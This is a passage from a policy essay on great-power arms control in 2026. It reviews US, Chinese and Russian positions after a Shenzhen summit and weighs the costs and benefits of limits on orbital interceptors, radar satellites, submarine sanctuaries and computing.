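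The nuclear powers are nevertheless talking. On 19 November, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention AI or limit any weapons. Its other points concern United Nations reform, petroleum and international courts. In October, officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT held one of the informal consultations that began in 2010. None of the five has publicly described the results, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

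The United States wants an agreement that includes China. *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a "new era" of arms control and that the Trump administration surprised many observers by pushing for talks in Shenzhen on nuclear cuts. But American officials also doubt that some treaties can work. In October, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and argued that the test-ban treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a complete ban.

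China has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) connects this reluctance to China's smaller arsenal. China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 but did not continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons and did not repeat the demand for prior cuts. This could be a sign of flexibility, but one omission is weak evidence. Perry World House considers it essential for any new approach to understand China's thinking, and refers readers to *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), in which the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang discusses China's arms control tradition and how the country has learned about nuclear weapons.

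Apart from its rejected offer on the New START limits, Russia has been cautious. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). The day after the Shenzhen summit, he saw no grounds to expect formal two- or three-party arms control talks, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported. He added that it would be rash to define stability by nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon are appearing. On that view, future talks could also cover missile defence and AI. Five days later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would continue work on the summit's topics, possibly including nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

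Each government therefore has reasons both to talk and to delay. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. An agreement that looks impossible in late 2026 could become possible quite suddenly, and negotiators would be better prepared if experts had already worked out how to verify compliance.

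### Premise 4: the benefits exceed the costs

The main drawback of limiting orbital interceptors is losing a possible defence against a small attack. Suppose a North Korean attack would do a tenth as much damage as a war with Russia or China, and the interceptors would stop it every time. A ban would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the larger war by more than a tenth of the chance of a North Korean attack. If the chance of a North Korean attack were 1 percent over a decade, the ban would have to lower the chance of the larger war by only 0.1 percentage points.

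Nobody can measure such small changes in risk. But the interceptors would not work every time, and the United States could keep its ground-based ones, so the real loss would be smaller. A ban would also save money, one of Schelling and Halperin's aims. This limit probably does more good than harm.

The arguments for and against limits are more evenly matched for radar satellites, which armed forces also need in conventional wars, and for submarine sanctuaries. A sanctuary in the Barents Sea would disadvantage the United States less than one in the South China Sea, so stability is a stronger argument for such limits in some places than in others.

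A strict limit on computing does worst by this standard, because it would hold back civilian and defensive research, and a navy could probably still improve its sonar software.
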